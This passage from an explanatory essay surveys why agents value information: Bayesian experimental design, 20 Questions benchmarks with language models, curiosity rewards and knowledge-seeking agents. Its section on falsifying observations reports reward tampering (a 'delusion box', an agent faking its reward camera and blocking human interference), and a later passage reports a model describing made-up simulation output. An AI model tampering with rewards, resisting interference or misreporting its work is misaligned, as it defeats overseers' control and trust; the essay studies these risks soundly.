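For an optimal agent and a transition with probability one half, the error is at most 0.10 if *n* is 51 and 0.05 if *n* is 201. The longer the plans an agent can carry out, the more accurately it must in effect know what its actions do. An agent that cares only about the next state may not need a model of what its actions do. Even if it always picks the best action, it may be impossible to infer any of the transition probabilities from its choices.

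The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of the state or act partly at random. Knowing what actions do is therefore useful for a wide range of long-term goals. This is the main reason to expect capable agents to value experiments when nobody has recorded the results they need.

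### Wanting an actuator in order to learn

Everitt and colleagues offer a way to tell whether an agent wants an actuator for what it could learn or for what it could do directly. In their diagrams, an agent has an intervention incentive for a variable if controlling that variable would raise the highest expected utility the agent can achieve.

In the fitness example, where a system uses step counts to recommend calories, better tracker firmware would help the system because more accurate step counts would lead to better advice. Making the person more active would also help, because activity improves fitness directly. One can tell these two reasons for control apart by removing the observations the agent has no use for, then following the arrows from the variable to the utility. If every route passes through the agent's own decision, the agent has a reason to control the variable only for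 the sake of information. If some route avoids the decision, the agent has a reason to control the variable for the variable's own effect on utility. A variable can have both kinds of route.

In the coin puzzle, an agent about to bet on one toss of the bent coin could use the mechanical hand for practice tosses. These affect its winnings only by informing its bet, so the incentive is for information. If the hand could also make the toss that counts and put the coin down heads up, the agent would have an incentive for direct control.

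This suggests a rough test of an agent's motives. An agent that wants an actuator only to learn should lose interest if it can't see the results or already knows the answer. An agent that still wants the actuator after the experiment probably has another use for it, though that use may be another experiment.

Incentives to observe and to control don't always coincide. Dirty gym clothes are evidence that someone has exercised, so the fitness system may benefit from observing them. But dirtying the clothes in some other way would not make anyone fitter.

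Even a system whose only task is to answer questions can have an incentive for direct control. Everitt and colleagues describe one that is rewarded for correct predictions. If people trust it and it predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors may lose confidence and cause the bankruptcy. The system could therefore score well either by learning more about the company or by making its prediction come true. Everitt and colleagues discuss a remedy that Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2017. After each question, a random draw decides whether people read the answer. If they do, the reward is zero whatever happens. If nobody reads it, the system is later rewarded for accuracy. The system therefore never has both the ability to influence the world through its answer and a reason to do so.

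Most actions both change things and teach the agent something. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) define an action as an intervention together with a set of variables that the agent observes. The agent values an action both for its outcome and for what it reveals about the causal model.

An agent that chooses actions only for their expected outcomes may never discover that it is wrong, because its false beliefs may make the most informative experiment look like the worst available action. In one example, a tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because its members believe that the sun would not rise without it. The sun always rises, as they expect. They could test their theory by sleeping in for a day, but they think that this would be a disaster. In another example, a colonial governor in India offers a bounty for dead cobras, so people start breeding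 them, and some escape. The governor does learn from this, because his theory can't explain why there are now more cobras.

### Choosing the best experiment

Bayesian experimental design is the branch of statistics that works out which experiment to run. In 1956, the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed judging an experiment by its expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty that it should bring:

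EIG(*x*) = H(θ) − Σ<sub>y</sub> P(*y* | *x*) H(θ | *y*, *x*)

Here θ is the unknown quantity, *x* is the experiment and *y* ranges over its possible results. H is entropy in bits, the sum of −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* over all the possibilities.

Suppose exactly one of a machine's eight parts is faulty, and each is equally likely to be the faulty one. The uncertainty is log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 bits. A technician can connect any group of parts to a tester, which shows whether the group includes the faulty part.

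| Parts in the group | Probability that the fault is among them | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | 0.54 bits |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.81 bits |
| 3 | 3/8 | 0.95 bits |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1 bit |

Testing a single part has one chance in eight of removing all 3 bits of uncertainty. Otherwise seven parts could still be faulty, and the technician has gained only log<sub>2</sub> 8 − log<sub>2</sub> 7, or about 0.19 bits. The average gain is about 0.54 bits. Testing four parts at once always gains 1 bit, because it halves the number of parts that could be faulty. Repeated halving is certain to find the fault in three tests. Testing the parts one at a time takes (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 7)/8, or about 4.4 tests on average, and may take seven.

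The best test depends on what the technician already believes. If one part has a 60 per cent chance of being the faulty one and the other seven share the rest equally, testing that part alone gives 0.97 bits of information, while testing it together with three others gives 0.78.

When results are noisy, it is often easier to calculate the same quantity the other way round:

EIG(*x*) = H(*y* | *x*) − Σ<sub>θ</sub> P(θ) H(*y* | θ, *x*)

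Expected information gain is the uncertainty about the result, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the truth. If the tester gives the right reading only 80 per cent of the time, testing four parts brings 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. A result can be hard to predict and still teach the agent nothing it wanted to know. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking people about their favourite ice cream to learn their taste in films. The answer is very hard to predict, but knowing their taste in films perfectly would not make it any easier, so the expected information gain is zero.

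The formula also applies to the mice. If all three explanations are equally likely, watching another mouse yields no information, while giving one the bacterium and checking for inflammation yields about 0.06 bits. Each mouse is weak evidence, so the agent would need dozens. Once it has established that the bacterium is not a cause, more trials of the same kind yield no information, and it should start inflaming mice and checking for the bacterium, which yields about 0.07 bits per mouse at first. Sequential design means repeating this calculation after every result, with the latest posterior in place of the original probabilities.

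An agent that looks only one step ahead can miss good plans, both when it chooses tests and when it allocates its own thinking. Suppose the technician could spend one turn calibrating the unreliable tester to make it perfectly reliable. Calibration gives no information about the fault, so an agent that always picked the most informative next step would never do it. But calibrating and then running three tests gives all 3 bits, while running four tests without calibration gives at most 1.1.

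Costs can also change the best choice. If every connection to the tester costs £1, halving costs £7 (4 + 2 + 1), while testing the parts one at a time costs about £4.40 on average. If the machine also loses more than about £1.90 in output during each test, halving becomes cheaper again because it takes fewer tests.

The number of bits an experiment yields does not measure how useful it is. Suppose the eight parts sit on two circuit boards, four on each, and the technician can only replace a whole board. Testing all four parts on one board yields 1 bit and shows which board to replace. Testing two parts from each board also yields 1 bit, but it leaves the boards equally suspect, so by itself it is useless. Letting θ stand for the faulty board instead of the faulty part fixes this, because the first test then yields 1 bit and the second yields 0. Similarly, Choudhury and colleagues advise that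 a system that asks a user what program to write may do better to reduce its uncertainty about the program's output than about its code, since many different pieces of code do the same thing.

### The computing behind a good experiment

Finding the best experiment can be hard. The technician can divide eight parts into two groups in 127 ways, and a hundred parts in more than 10<sup>29</sup>. With eight equally likely parts, only the size of the group matters, so a short table is enough. When the probabilities are unequal and the results are noisy, an agent may have to evaluate each test separately, averaging over every possible truth and result. Planning ahead multiplies the work, because looking three tests ahead with 127 possible tests, each with two results, gives about 16 million sequences.

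Computing, in turn, lets an agent learn more from each experiment. Finding one faulty part among a million takes 20 tests if each test halves the number of suspects, but about half a million on average if the parts are tested one at a time. Computing can therefore replace experiments up to a point. A test with two possible results provides at most 1 bit, so finding the fault among eight equally likely suspects takes at least three tests on average, however well they are planned. In this kind of problem, laboratories and processors make each other more useful to an agent.

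Choudhury and colleagues measured this trade with language models playing 20 Questions, in which a player tries to identify a hidden target with up to 20 yes-or-no questions. At each turn their method, BED-LLM, does the following:

1. The model lists at least 15 targets, if it can, that might fit the answers so far. It then checks each one against every earlier answer and drops those that don't fit.
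2. The model proposes 15 possible questions.
3. For each question, the method takes the model's own probabilities for the answers, given each target on the list, and uses them to estimate the expected information gain.
4. The model asks the question with the highest estimate and adds the answer to the record.

They tested six models from 2024 on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 miscellaneous things. On average, BED-LLM raised the success rate by 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the same model to ask good questions. With GPT-4o, success on animals rose from 45 to 93 per cent. Without the checking in step 1, it was only 25 per cent, because the model kept considering animals that earlier answers had ruled out. The explicit calculation also helped, since GPT-4o reached only 70 per cent when it was given the same candidate questions and picked the one it judged most informative.

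Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, took 26 minutes to play all 100 animal games with plain prompting and won 45 per cent. With BED-LLM and the same number of questions, it took about two and a half hours, 5.6 times as long, and won 95 per cent, roughly twice as many. An alternative way of estimating information gain took more than 41 hours and won only 68 per cent, so the benefit of extra computing depends on how the method uses it.

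This setting is favourable because another language model answered the questions, and most of them had clear answers. BED-LLM also recommended films better than plain prompting did when each had five multiple-choice questions to learn a user's taste, but the margin was smaller. Asking a question is an observation, not an intervention, so the game doesn't test whether a model can design an experiment on the physical world. The calculation for such an experiment would have the same form, but the model would need good probabilities for the results of actions that perhaps nobody has tried.

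An agent can also do much of the computing in advance. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, ASIG, for training models to ask informative questions without explicit calculation during the game. ASIG uses reinforcement learning. The model gained 5 points for a correct guess and lost 1 for any other question. In the second half of training, it also earned a reward equal to the expected information gain of its question. At each step it tried eight continuations of the same game, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely.

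They trained two versions of Qwen2.5, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, on 1,000 targets in 20 categories, then tested them on animals and plants, which were not among the 20. The figures are percentages of games won.

| Model and category | No extra training | ASIG | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, animals | 7.6 | 21.0 | 19.2 |
| 7 billion parameters, plants | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.8 |
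| 14 billion parameters, animals | 35.0 | 39.2 | 26.4 |
| 14 billion parameters, plants | 11.8 | 13.6 | 21.0 |

ASIG took no longer to play than the untrained model and was 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM. It more than doubled the smaller model's success rate but helped the larger one only a little. BED-LLM did much worse in these tests than in the original ones, and on animals it made the larger model worse. Part of the reason may be that Hartmann and colleagues used a reimplementation and counted only guesses the model made within its 20 questions, whereas Choudhury and colleagues also asked for a best guess outside the game.

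It is less clear how much the models learned about gathering information in general. After training, the smaller model guessed specific targets earlier, which might account for some of its improvement. Hartmann and colleagues have also not yet separated the effects of the information reward and the reward for winning. They tested the trained models on MediQ, in which a simulated doctor questions a simulated patient before choosing a diagnosis or other answer. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.7 to 47.6 per cent, and the share of cases in which it committed to a wrong answer fell from 36.1 to 33.4 per cent. The larger model's accuracy hardly changed, and it became slightly more overconfident.

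## Curiosity as a reward in reinforcement learning

In the second half of its training, ASIG rewarded a model for informative questions even in games the model went on to lose. A player who cared only about winning would ask many of the same questions, but she would stop once the answers no longer helped her. Her curiosity is instrumental because she explores expecting that what she learns will help her win. A designer can instead build curiosity into an agent by rewarding it for exploring, whether or not it learns anything useful.

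Built-in curiosity is common in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Many tasks give almost no guidance at first. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, mention a maze that pays only at the exit and a robot arm that has to complete a long sequence of movements before it earns anything. An agent that moves at random may never reach its first reward, so designers often add an intrinsic reward, which the agent receives for novelty, surprise or learning:

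total reward = reward from the task + β × intrinsic reward

The number β sets how much curiosity counts.

### An ideal planner needs no bonus

An agent that could plan perfectly would explore without any intrinsic reward. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) explain why in *BAMDP Shaping*, using the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, a framework that dates back to 1959. Each state in this framework combines the agent's physical position with everything it has done and seen, so an action that only gives the agent information still moves it to a new state, perhaps one from which it can expect more reward. The best plan over these states already includes the right amount of exploration.

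In their example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed, where each meal gives a reward of 21. Crawling to a neighbouring bush gives a reward of -5. The bush has better food with probability 0.1 and is otherwise bare. Suppose the better food gives 30 a meal and crawling back gives another -5. A caterpillar that tastes a bare bush and returns uses three steps and ends up with 73 less than if it had stayed. One that finds food gets 26 less on the way and then 9 more at every later meal. The trip increases expected total reward if the caterpillar has at least 77 steps left to live.

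Lidayan and colleagues divide the value of a state into two parts. The value of opportunity is the reward the agent could expect from its physical position with only its initial knowledge. The value of information is the extra reward it can expect because of what it has learned since. Watching random television for an hour doesn't increase the value of information, but searching an empty section of a maze does, because the agent can then concentrate on the rest.

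The size of the calculation makes it difficult. With four actions and two possible observations at each step, there are more than a billion billion possible histories of 20 steps. Common reinforcement learning algorithms don't attempt such a calculation or directly account for the value of information. An intrinsic reward is a substitute that takes little computation. It rewards the agent for something easy to measure, which designers hope will rise and fall with the value of information.

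### Five intrinsic rewards

In the formulas below, *s*<sub>t</sub> is what the agent observes at step *t*, *h*<sub>t</sub> is everything that happened before step *t*, and *m*<sub>t</sub> is the agent's predictive model after learning from step *t*.

A visit-count reward pays for observations that the agent has rarely made. If it has made this one *N* times before, the reward is

1/√(*N*(*s*<sub>t</sub>) + 1)

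If the curiosity reward is one divided by the square root of the number of times an agent has visited a state, it is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. Exact counts are of little use with camera images, because two images are hardly ever identical. In 2016 Marc Bellemare and colleagues therefore proposed a "pseudo-count", which they infer from how much a model's probability for an observation rises after the model is trained on it once more.

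A prediction-error reward pays for surprise:

−log<sub>2</sub> P(*s*<sub>t</sub> | *h*<sub>t</sub>, *m*<sub>t−1</sub>)

Many programs use the squared distance between the predicted and actual observation instead.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding learning progress in 1991. The agent earns the improvement in its model's prediction of an observation once the model has learned from it:

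log<sub>2</sub> P(*s*<sub>t</sub> | *h*<sub>t</sub>, *m*<sub>t</sub>) − log<sub>2</sub> P(*s*<sub>t</sub> | *h*<sub>t</sub>, *m*<sub>t−1</sub>)

An information-gain reward measures the change in the agent's beliefs about which world θ it is in:

Σ<sub>θ</sub> P(θ | *h*<sub>t</sub>, *s*<sub>t</sub>) log<sub>2</sub> [P(θ | *h*<sub>t</sub>, *s*<sub>t</sub>)/P(θ | *h*<sub>t</sub>)]

Its expected value is Lindley's measure of an experiment, applied at every step.

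Empowerment concerns control instead of learning. It is the largest amount of information that the agent's actions *A* could carry about a later observation *Y*, over all ways of choosing the actions at random:

max<sub>P(A)</sub> I(*A*; *Y*)

An agent has one bit of empowerment if it has a switch that turns a visible lamp on or off, and zero if the switch is disconnected.

These rewards can differ greatly for the same event. Suppose an agent watches someone toss the bent coin, which is equally likely to have a 30 or a 70 per cent chance of landing heads.

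| Reward | First toss, if it lands heads | Average toss, once the agent knows that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count | 1 | Falls slowly towards 0 |
| Prediction error | 1 bit | 0.88 bits |
| Learning progress | 0.21 bits | 0 |
| Information gain | 0.12 bits | 0 |
| Empowerment | 0 | 0 |

### The noisy television

An agent with a prediction-error reward would watch the coin forever. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) prove in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* that the formula for noisy experiments applies here too, so expected surprise is expected information gain plus the noise that learning can't remove. For the first toss, that is 1 = 0.12 + 0.88. As the agent learns, the expected information gain falls to zero, while the noise stays at 0.88.

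An agent rewarded for its prediction errors can get stuck on random noise, a problem Schmidhuber had recognised by 1991. The usual example comes from 2018, when Yuri Burda and colleagues described a curious agent that finds a television showing random pictures. Watching never makes the next picture predictable, so the agent keeps collecting its reward and stops exploring. The television may already be on, or the agent may hold the remote control and discover that pressing a button brings up a new random picture. Lidayan and colleagues note that an agent rewarded for accurate predictions may instead sit in front of a blank wall, which is easy to predict.

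One remedy is to estimate the noise and subtract it from the prediction error. Another is Burda and colleagues' random network distillation, which rewards the agent for errors in predicting the output of a fixed, randomly initialized network that processes each observation. That output depends only on the observation, so the errors should fall as the observation becomes familiar. But new static stays unfamiliar for a long time, and Hou and colleagues object that the method needs massive amounts of data before it filters out the noise.

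Their own method returns to rewarding learning progress. One network predicts the next observation, and a second estimates the error that the first network's previous version would have made. The reward is the logarithm of that estimated error minus the logarithm of the current error. When the agent watches a noisy television, the two errors are about the same, so the reward is close to zero. In their tests, the agent explored more of a three-dimensional maze than agents with rival rewards, and scored higher in Atari games with noise added. They still call exploration that is robust to such noise an open problem.

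Learning progress is also hard to calculate for the large sequence models now widely used for prediction. These models can learn from examples in their input without retraining, which makes them quick to use. But Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward calculated from finitely many of such a model's predictions equals the expected information gain in every environment. When the result of an action doesn't depend on the current state, as when a researcher picks the next experiment from a fixed list, one of their rewards approaches the information gain as the sequence of experiments gets longer.

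Lidayan and colleagues change what the agent is paid for. They choose a quantity φ that can rise only to some limit and never falls, such as the best accuracy the model has so far achieved on a fixed set of test cases. The intrinsic reward at each step is then

γφ(*h*<sub>t</sub>) − φ(*h*<sub>t−1</sub>)

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward one step later worth γ times as much. Because φ has a limit, watching television can't keep increasing it, and the bonus eventually stops affecting which behaviour is best.

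### An alarm that may never ring

An agent that maximizes its intrinsic reward perfectly may still miss the most informative experience available. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) constructs a simple environment that separates the rewards.

A machine has an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. The agent's first action permanently selects one of two modes. In inspection mode, the machine immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then its display goes dark. In play mode, the machine never reveals this, but the display stays on. The agent knows from the start that its choice of button sets the digit on the display and that a fair coin sets the colour. The agent alternates between observing the display and observing the alarm, which it can hear in both modes.

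Inspecting provides strictly better evidence than playing. An agent that inspected could simulate display readings by tossing its own coin and combine them with what it heard from the alarm, producing a record statistically identical to that of an agent that played. An agent that played can't reproduce the inspector's record, because after any finite silence the alarm might still ring later. This comparison extends Blackwell's order from single experiments to whole ways of acting.

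For the rewards that depend on beliefs, Viteri and colleagues give the agent a probability of 1/2 that the alarm never rings, 1/4 that it rings at the first opportunity, 1/8 at the second, and so on.

| Reward | Choice | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count | Play, if the agent adds up its rewards over 64 steps or more | A dark display gives the same reading every time |
| Prediction error | Play, at any discount factor below 1 | The random colours never become predictable |
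| Empowerment | Play, at any discount factor below 1 | The buttons control the digit, but nothing controls the alarm |
| Information gain | Inspect, at any discount factor below 1 | Inspection brings the same information sooner |

With visit counts, an agent that inspects earns at most about 65 over 1,000 steps, while one that plays can earn at least 85. With prediction error, the first observation earns 2 bits in either mode. After that, the live display adds one bit every other step, and the dark display adds nothing.

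An agent rewarded for information gain inspects only because it values early rewards more than late ones, or because it stops counting them after a finite time. If it added up its information gain indefinitely, it would expect 2 bits in either mode. Inspection provides one of those bits at once, whereas the player gets both by listening to the alarm.

How much the player loses without the inspection depends on the standard used to judge its evidence. After ten silent opportunities, it would put the probability of a later ring at 1 in 1,025, so lacking the inspection would matter little unless it had to act early. Viteri and colleagues use a stricter standard, which requires the agent's evidence to be adequate in every possible world, including those where the alarm rings very late. This standard suits a designer who doesn't trust the agent's starting probabilities.

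They also prove that two belief-based rewards avoid the fault if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero probability. Under these conditions, a policy that acquires strictly better evidence than another also earns more total reward, whether the reward is information gain or the sum of the squared changes in the agent's probabilities. The result doesn't cover the alarm because it could ring at infinitely many different times.

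Rewarding the absolute changes, without squaring them, fails even with 16 worlds. Suppose one action reveals four unknown bits at once, while another reveals three of them one at a time and never the fourth. Learning all four bits at once changes the probabilities by a total of 1.875, while learning each single bit changes them by 1, for a total of 3. An agent with this reward therefore prefers the second action, even though it learns less and takes longer. The information gain is 4 bits for the first action and 3 bits for the second.

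Schmidhuber's later version of learning progress rewards an agent for finding shorter descriptions of its past observations. Viteri and colleagues test it on a machine with two buttons. One reveals an unknown fact as a 0 or a 1, the other produces a random 0 or 1, and whichever answer comes first repeats for ever. Both buttons produce similar records, so a compression program with no information about the wiring provides no basis for choosing the informative one. For at least one of the two possible wirings, no choice earns more reward than pressing the random button.

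These proofs concern agents that maximize their rewards perfectly, which trained agents rarely do. Viteri and colleagues also propose a score that rises with every improvement in evidence, but no algorithm can calculate it in general. They tested a simplified version on 22 small groups of worlds. It did better than the squared-change reward in 18, worse in 2 and equally well in 2. An earlier test had produced no wins.

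### Agents that want only knowledge

If a designer removes the task and leaves only the curiosity, information becomes the agent's final goal. Laurent Orseau introduced such an agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011). Unlike AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent, it does not need a teacher to define its rewards. Orseau placed it halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor that Yudkowsky used as his standard.

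Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, distinguish two versions. Both weigh possible environments as Solomonoff induction weighs hypotheses. Let *w*(ν) be the agent's current probability for environment ν, and let ξ(*e*) be its overall probability for a future sequence of observations *e*, averaged over all environments. The entropy-seeking agent chooses the plan that maximizes

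−Σ<sub>e</sub> ξ(*e*) log<sub>2</sub> ξ(*e*)

while the information-seeking agent maximizes

Σ<sub>ν</sub> *w*(ν) Σ<sub>e</sub> ν(*e*) log<sub>2</sub> [ν(*e*)/ξ(*e*)]

The entropy-seeker looks for any future it can't predict, whereas the information-seeker looks for one whose probability depends on which of the possible environments it is in. The quantity the entropy-seeker maximizes is larger by the average noise in those environments, just as expected surprise exceeds information gain. Noise therefore distracts the entropy-seeker. If both agents know that nothing is random, they behave identically, and Leike and Hutter report that both eventually act optimally in every deterministic environment.

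In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) ran simplified versions of these agents in a small maze. When the maze contained a source of noise, the entropy-seekers stayed by it and hardly explored, while the information-seeker explored normally. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) showed that the information-seeker doesn't treat noise as information and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. A trap would presumably end its learning, so survival here is a means to gaining knowledge.

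No real machine could run the full versions of these agents, which have to weigh every possible program. Leike and Hutter prove that a computer could approach nearly optimal behaviour for a fixed lifetime by repeatedly improving its guesses, but with no way to determine when a guess was good enough. Studying these agents also can't show whether a knowledge-seeker would prefer a laboratory to more processors, because they are defined as having all the computing power they need.

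### Falsifying one's own observations

An agent might also change its observations without changing the world. In 2011, Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent do this. As Hibbard (2012) explains in *Model-based Utility Functions*, the agent chooses any function, and the box applies it to each observation before the agent receives it.

Ring and Orseau considered four agents and argued that three of them would use the box. An agent that seeks reward would set the box to report the maximum reward at every step. An agent with a goal defined by its observations would make the box show that it had reached the goal. An agent that seeks correct predictions could make every observation the same. Their arguments are not complete proofs, but the one about reward is simple. Suppose the agent earns an average reward of 0.7 without the box and 1 with it. If *p* is the agent's probability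 that the box exists, trying to use the box is worth at least *p*, and ignoring it is worth at most 0.7*p* + (1 − *p*). Trying to use the box is therefore better whenever *p* exceeds about 0.77, and the agent can raise *p* that far by exploring.

Aslanides simulated something similar. A reward-seeking agent searched a maze for a tile that dispensed rewards, until it came within six steps of a tile that would make all its observations maximally rewarding. It went straight to that tile and afterwards ignored everything else.

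Ring and Orseau argued that the fourth agent, which seeks knowledge, would not consistently use the box. It might try the box to find out how it works. After that, by the data-processing inequality, it can't learn more from the altered record than it would have from the original.

Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that an advanced reward-seeking agent might look for ways to tamper with its reward. In their example, a box displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses, that its reward is the number on the box and that its reward is whatever number the camera reads. It can test them by holding a paper with a high number in front of the camera. If the reward matches the number on the paper, the agent gets the most reward by controlling the camera's view and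 preventing anyone from interfering. The argument assumes, among other things, that the agent thinks of both hypotheses, has no strong bias towards the first and can run the test without losing much reward.

An agent like this learns a fact from a real experiment, then uses it to falsify the readings from one of its sensors. It would still need accurate readings from its other sensors, for example to notice someone coming to take the paper away. An agent can therefore tamper with one sensor and still have a strong interest in information. Unlike the information-seeker, though, this agent has no reason to keep a sensor accurate if a false reading would give it more reward.

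Hibbard's remedy is to define an agent's utility on its model of the world instead of on its observations. For instance, he wants his dogs to be happy, and when they are out of sight he judges whether they are from his beliefs about them. A device that showed him pictures of contented dogs would only make those beliefs less accurate, so he has a reason to avoid it. He supports the proposal with two worked examples but gives no general proof. The proposal also requires the designer to specify something like "dog" in terms that will match a model the agent hasn't learned yet.

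### The danger of trying everything

An agent can also harm itself by learning too thoroughly. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that an agent guaranteed to become optimal will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated if one assumption about its environment holds.

The theorem covers agents that are "strongly asymptotically optimal". In every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, such an agent's expected reward approaches, with probability 1, the best it could achieve from its current position. This standard is weak in one respect, because an agent that has fallen into a trap still counts as optimal if it could do no better there. The theorem also assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever, a condition called No Heaven.

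1. Suppose the agent stops trying some course of action, although it keeps getting the opportunity.
2. There is another possible environment that matches everything the agent will ever see, but in which one more try would have brought maximal reward for ever.
3. In that environment the agent never makes the extra try, so it falls short of the best by a fixed amount again and again. This contradicts the guarantee.
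4. The agent must therefore try every computable course of action infinitely often, in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.
5. If one of these courses destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the probability of surviving *n* separate tries is at most (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>, which approaches zero. With ε at 1 per cent, it falls below 1 per cent after 500 tries.

The agent can avoid destruction only if it permanently loses the opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before it could no longer harm itself. They prove a similar result for agents that become optimal only on average over time. The theorem also applies to any other event, which either happens or becomes inaccessible.

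Much work in reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake, which is true of most games but not of a robot near a cliff. The conclusion depends as much on the guarantee as on the possibility of unrecoverable mistakes. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He was right never to test this, even though he may have been missing a great deal.

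An agent that weighs the value of information may likewise stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action either gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 at every step from then on, or never gives a reward. The agent assigns "never" a probability of 1/2 and "from the start" a probability of 1/4, and its discount factor is 0.9. Trying the second action once at the start raises its expected reward per step from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99 per cent sure that the action will never give a reward. Another try would then bring an expected reward per step of at most 0.46, so the agent should keep to the safe action for good, and it would never find out if the second action did start giving rewards.

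Cohen and colleagues propose a compromise in which a mentor does the exploring. Their agent is more likely to hand control to the mentor when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. They prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of handing over control falls to zero. The agent avoids reckless experiments as long as the mentor does.

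### Telling the two kinds of curiosity apart

An agent with built-in curiosity may keep exploring after it has nothing useful left to learn. Lidayan and colleagues gave a learning program 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. With a bonus for varied behaviour, the program found the right lever but kept pulling others to collect the bonus. When the bonus was instead based on the number of different levers it had ever tried, the program explored more than it did with no bonus, and then settled on the rewarding lever.

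The second bonus fades, so a well-designed intrinsic reward can leave an agent that looks like one whose curiosity is instrumental. To tell them apart, an observer could offer the agent something new that has no bearing on its task. Humans seem to distinguish useful information from information that is merely new. Lidayan and Acerbi (2025), in *Bayes-Adaptive Information Gathering*, gave people sources of information that differed in how likely they were to lead to rewards. In preliminary results, a model in which people estimate the value of information predicted their choices better than models of intrinsic motivation.

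Exploration by an agent with an intrinsic reward is weak evidence that information is a convergent instrumental goal, since its designers rewarded it for exploring. An agent that explores when only the task is rewarded is much better evidence. Lidayan and colleagues trained agents with only task rewards on a series of games, each with two levers and ten pulls. One lever gave a reward 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, but the agents didn't know which was which. A single reward makes it 90 per cent likely that the agent has found the better lever, so testing the other rarely helps much. Early in training, the agents tried both levers more often than was worthwhile, but they learned to explore less as training went on.

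## What current AI agents do when they lack information

Lidayan and colleagues trained agents that learned how much to explore in a game with two levers. A language-model agent, meaning a language model connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line, has to judge in far more varied situations whether a fact is worth getting. Researchers have measured how well such agents gather information when they are free to do so and, less thoroughly, whether they try to gain access that nobody gave them.

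### Language models against an ideal experimenter

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested language models in an artificial laboratory called ProteinWorld. Each of its five worlds contains eight classes of protein with invented names, so the models can't rely on their training data. A model has to identify a sample's class by choosing from six experiments. It receives the starting probability of each class and everything it needs to calculate how likely each class is to produce each result. After each result, it states its new probability for every class.

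For comparison, a program applied the rules of probability exactly and chose its own experiments. Five models that had to answer immediately did much worse. The average gap between each model's probability for the true class and the program's grew to more than 30 percentage points. The newer models often identified the most likely class but were much too sure of it, or not sure enough.

Three of the five models can also reason, meaning they write out intermediate steps before answering. With reasoning on, their probabilities were close to exact, and Google's Gemma-4-31B-it did as well as the ideal program throughout. The models had the same six experiments available either way, so without reasoning they had lacked processing rather than facts.

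In a harder version, no simple formula gives the probability of a result, so the model has to estimate it by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but could not run a simulation, and it sometimes reported made-up output from one. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal program.

ProteinWorld makes the task easier by supplying the probability of each result under each theory, which real scientists seldom know. Filbry and colleagues also tested models on 20 Questions, where those probabilities aren't supplied. Reasoning helped there too, but even the best model stayed mostly consistent with its earlier judgements for only about ten questions. Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning models could update their own beliefs about as successfully as under BED-LLM's stricter procedure, so the explicit calculation may matter less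 than it did for the models of 2024.

Models can also ask more questions than they need. In *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026) had seven models identify a hidden item in a table by asking about one attribute at a time. The largest table had 300 items and eight attributes, such as colour and material, with up to five values each. Three answers can distinguish at most 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 items, so even the best strategy sometimes needs a fourth question. The models steadily narrowed down the possibilities, but they all asked more questions than the best strategy would. They had no tools or scratchpad, so some of the extra questions may be due to trouble keeping track of the remaining items. All seven date from 2025 or earlier.

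### Ordering medical tests

Diagnosis is a more realistic test, because a doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. For each of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it started with a short summary and requested further details, which another model revealed only when asked. MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83 per cent of these cases, compared with 36 per cent for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80 per cent and the physicians scored 47 per cent.

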